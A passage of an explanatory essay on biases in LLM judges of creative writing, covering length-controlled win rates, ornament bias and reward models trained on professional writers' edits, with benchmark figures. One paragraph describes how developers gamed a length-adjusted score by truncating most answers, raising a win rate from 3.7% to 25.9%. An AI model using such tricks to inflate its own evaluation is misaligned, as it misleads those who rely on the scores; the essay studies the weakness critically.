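Here m is the model's advantage over the baseline, d adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates.

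Before the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on how wordy it was asked to be. Afterwards, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models to compare, that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places. Style adjustment changed Remeli and Hardt's rankings far less, but they used questions with known answers, which stories don't have.

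Dubois and colleagues say that the same method can handle other biases by adding terms to the formula. In the three-text example, a term for ornament could remove the whole bonus and leave scores of 7, 5 and 5, which is the right order. But somebody has to measure ornament first. A slop count would treat B and C differently although they are equally ornate, and the share of long words would miss the bell and the sexton. Human readers could rate a sample of stories for ornament, and a model trained on their ratings could rate the rest.

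The adjustment also removes too much if readers like some ornament. Suppose one extra unit of ornament adds 0.8 to a story's advantage in the judge's formula and 0.3 in the readers'. If two stories differ only by that unit, the judge picks the more ornate one 69% of the time and readers pick it 57% of the time. Setting the judge's ornament term to zero lowers its rate to 50%, which is biased against ornament because it is below the readers' rate. The right correction removes only the difference of 0.5, and finding it requires data on human preferences as well as the judge's.

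Correcting for length has the same problem. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an analysis that found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Correcting for length therefore removes some credit that those answers deserve. Ornate stories may likewise have more atmosphere or a stronger voice, and a regression can't easily separate the effect of those qualities on the judge's score from the effect of the ornate prose.

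Developers can game an adjusted score too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The adjustment treated the losses as an effect of shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the size of the length effect lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a milder effect without such a trick. Changing a model's target length moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

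### Training a judge on professional edits

The alternative is to change which writing the judge scores highly. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on professional writers' edits to machine-written paragraphs, which they had collected in an earlier study. Each of the 1,282 examples contains a paragraph before and after editing, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. They used 1,000 examples to train models to pick the edited version, predict the scores, or do both. The best model was trained to do both and was much smaller than the Llama model they also tried.

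One of their examples shows the taste they wanted to replace. An LLM compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate known for her unadorned style, with its own version of the same restaurant scene. In the LLM's version, the narrator explains that social class became visible to her in a pot of yogurt. The LLM preferred its own version and faulted Ernaux's descriptions for being literal.

On the full set of 4,729 pairs, the trained model was right 74.3% of the time, against 64.3% for the best LLM judge, OpenAI's o3. Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its accuracy from 40.9% to 54.3%, and more examples didn't help. These totals are averages over five collections, and the trained model's lead depends heavily on which ones are included:

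| Collection | Edit-trained model | o3 | GPT-4o | AI detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic Mirror (human against machine) | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| LAMP (drafts and edits like those used in training) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Art or Artifice (longer stories) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic (human against human) | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena (votes by the public) | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

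The detector's perfect score on Synthetic Mirror means a model could do well there just by recognising machine prose, and LAMP is the same kind of material the reward model trained on. On the other three collections, o3 averages 70.8% and the reward model 66.3%. So learning from edits clearly changed the model's preferences, but it's less clear that it made the model a better judge of unfamiliar writing than a strong LLM.

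In a more encouraging test, nine professional writers ranked a first draft, a randomly chosen machine edit of it, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of 20. The reward model's choice had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time. When two scores were within half a point, an individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time, so a small lead in score barely predicts which text a writer will prefer. Agreement was about 80% when the scores were more than three points apart.

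The training data also limits the model. Every example started as machine writing, so the model didn't fully learn to reward better human prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues later added 180 human paragraphs for a separate comparison of authors and models. They scored those by award-winning authors at 10 and those by students on graduate writing programmes at 7.5, without having anyone grade them. The model transfers only partly to other kinds of text. When Shaib and colleagues ran it on their material, the correlation between its scores and the editors' slop labels was 0.25 for news and 0.15 for answers to queries.

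The edits may have taught the model little about ornament in particular, because purple prose was one of the rarer faults that the writers corrected. Such a reward model could have learned to penalize clichés, which would lower B's score, without learning a consistent preference about C. A developer should check for this by scoring matched pairs of plain and freshly ornate passages before using the model for training.
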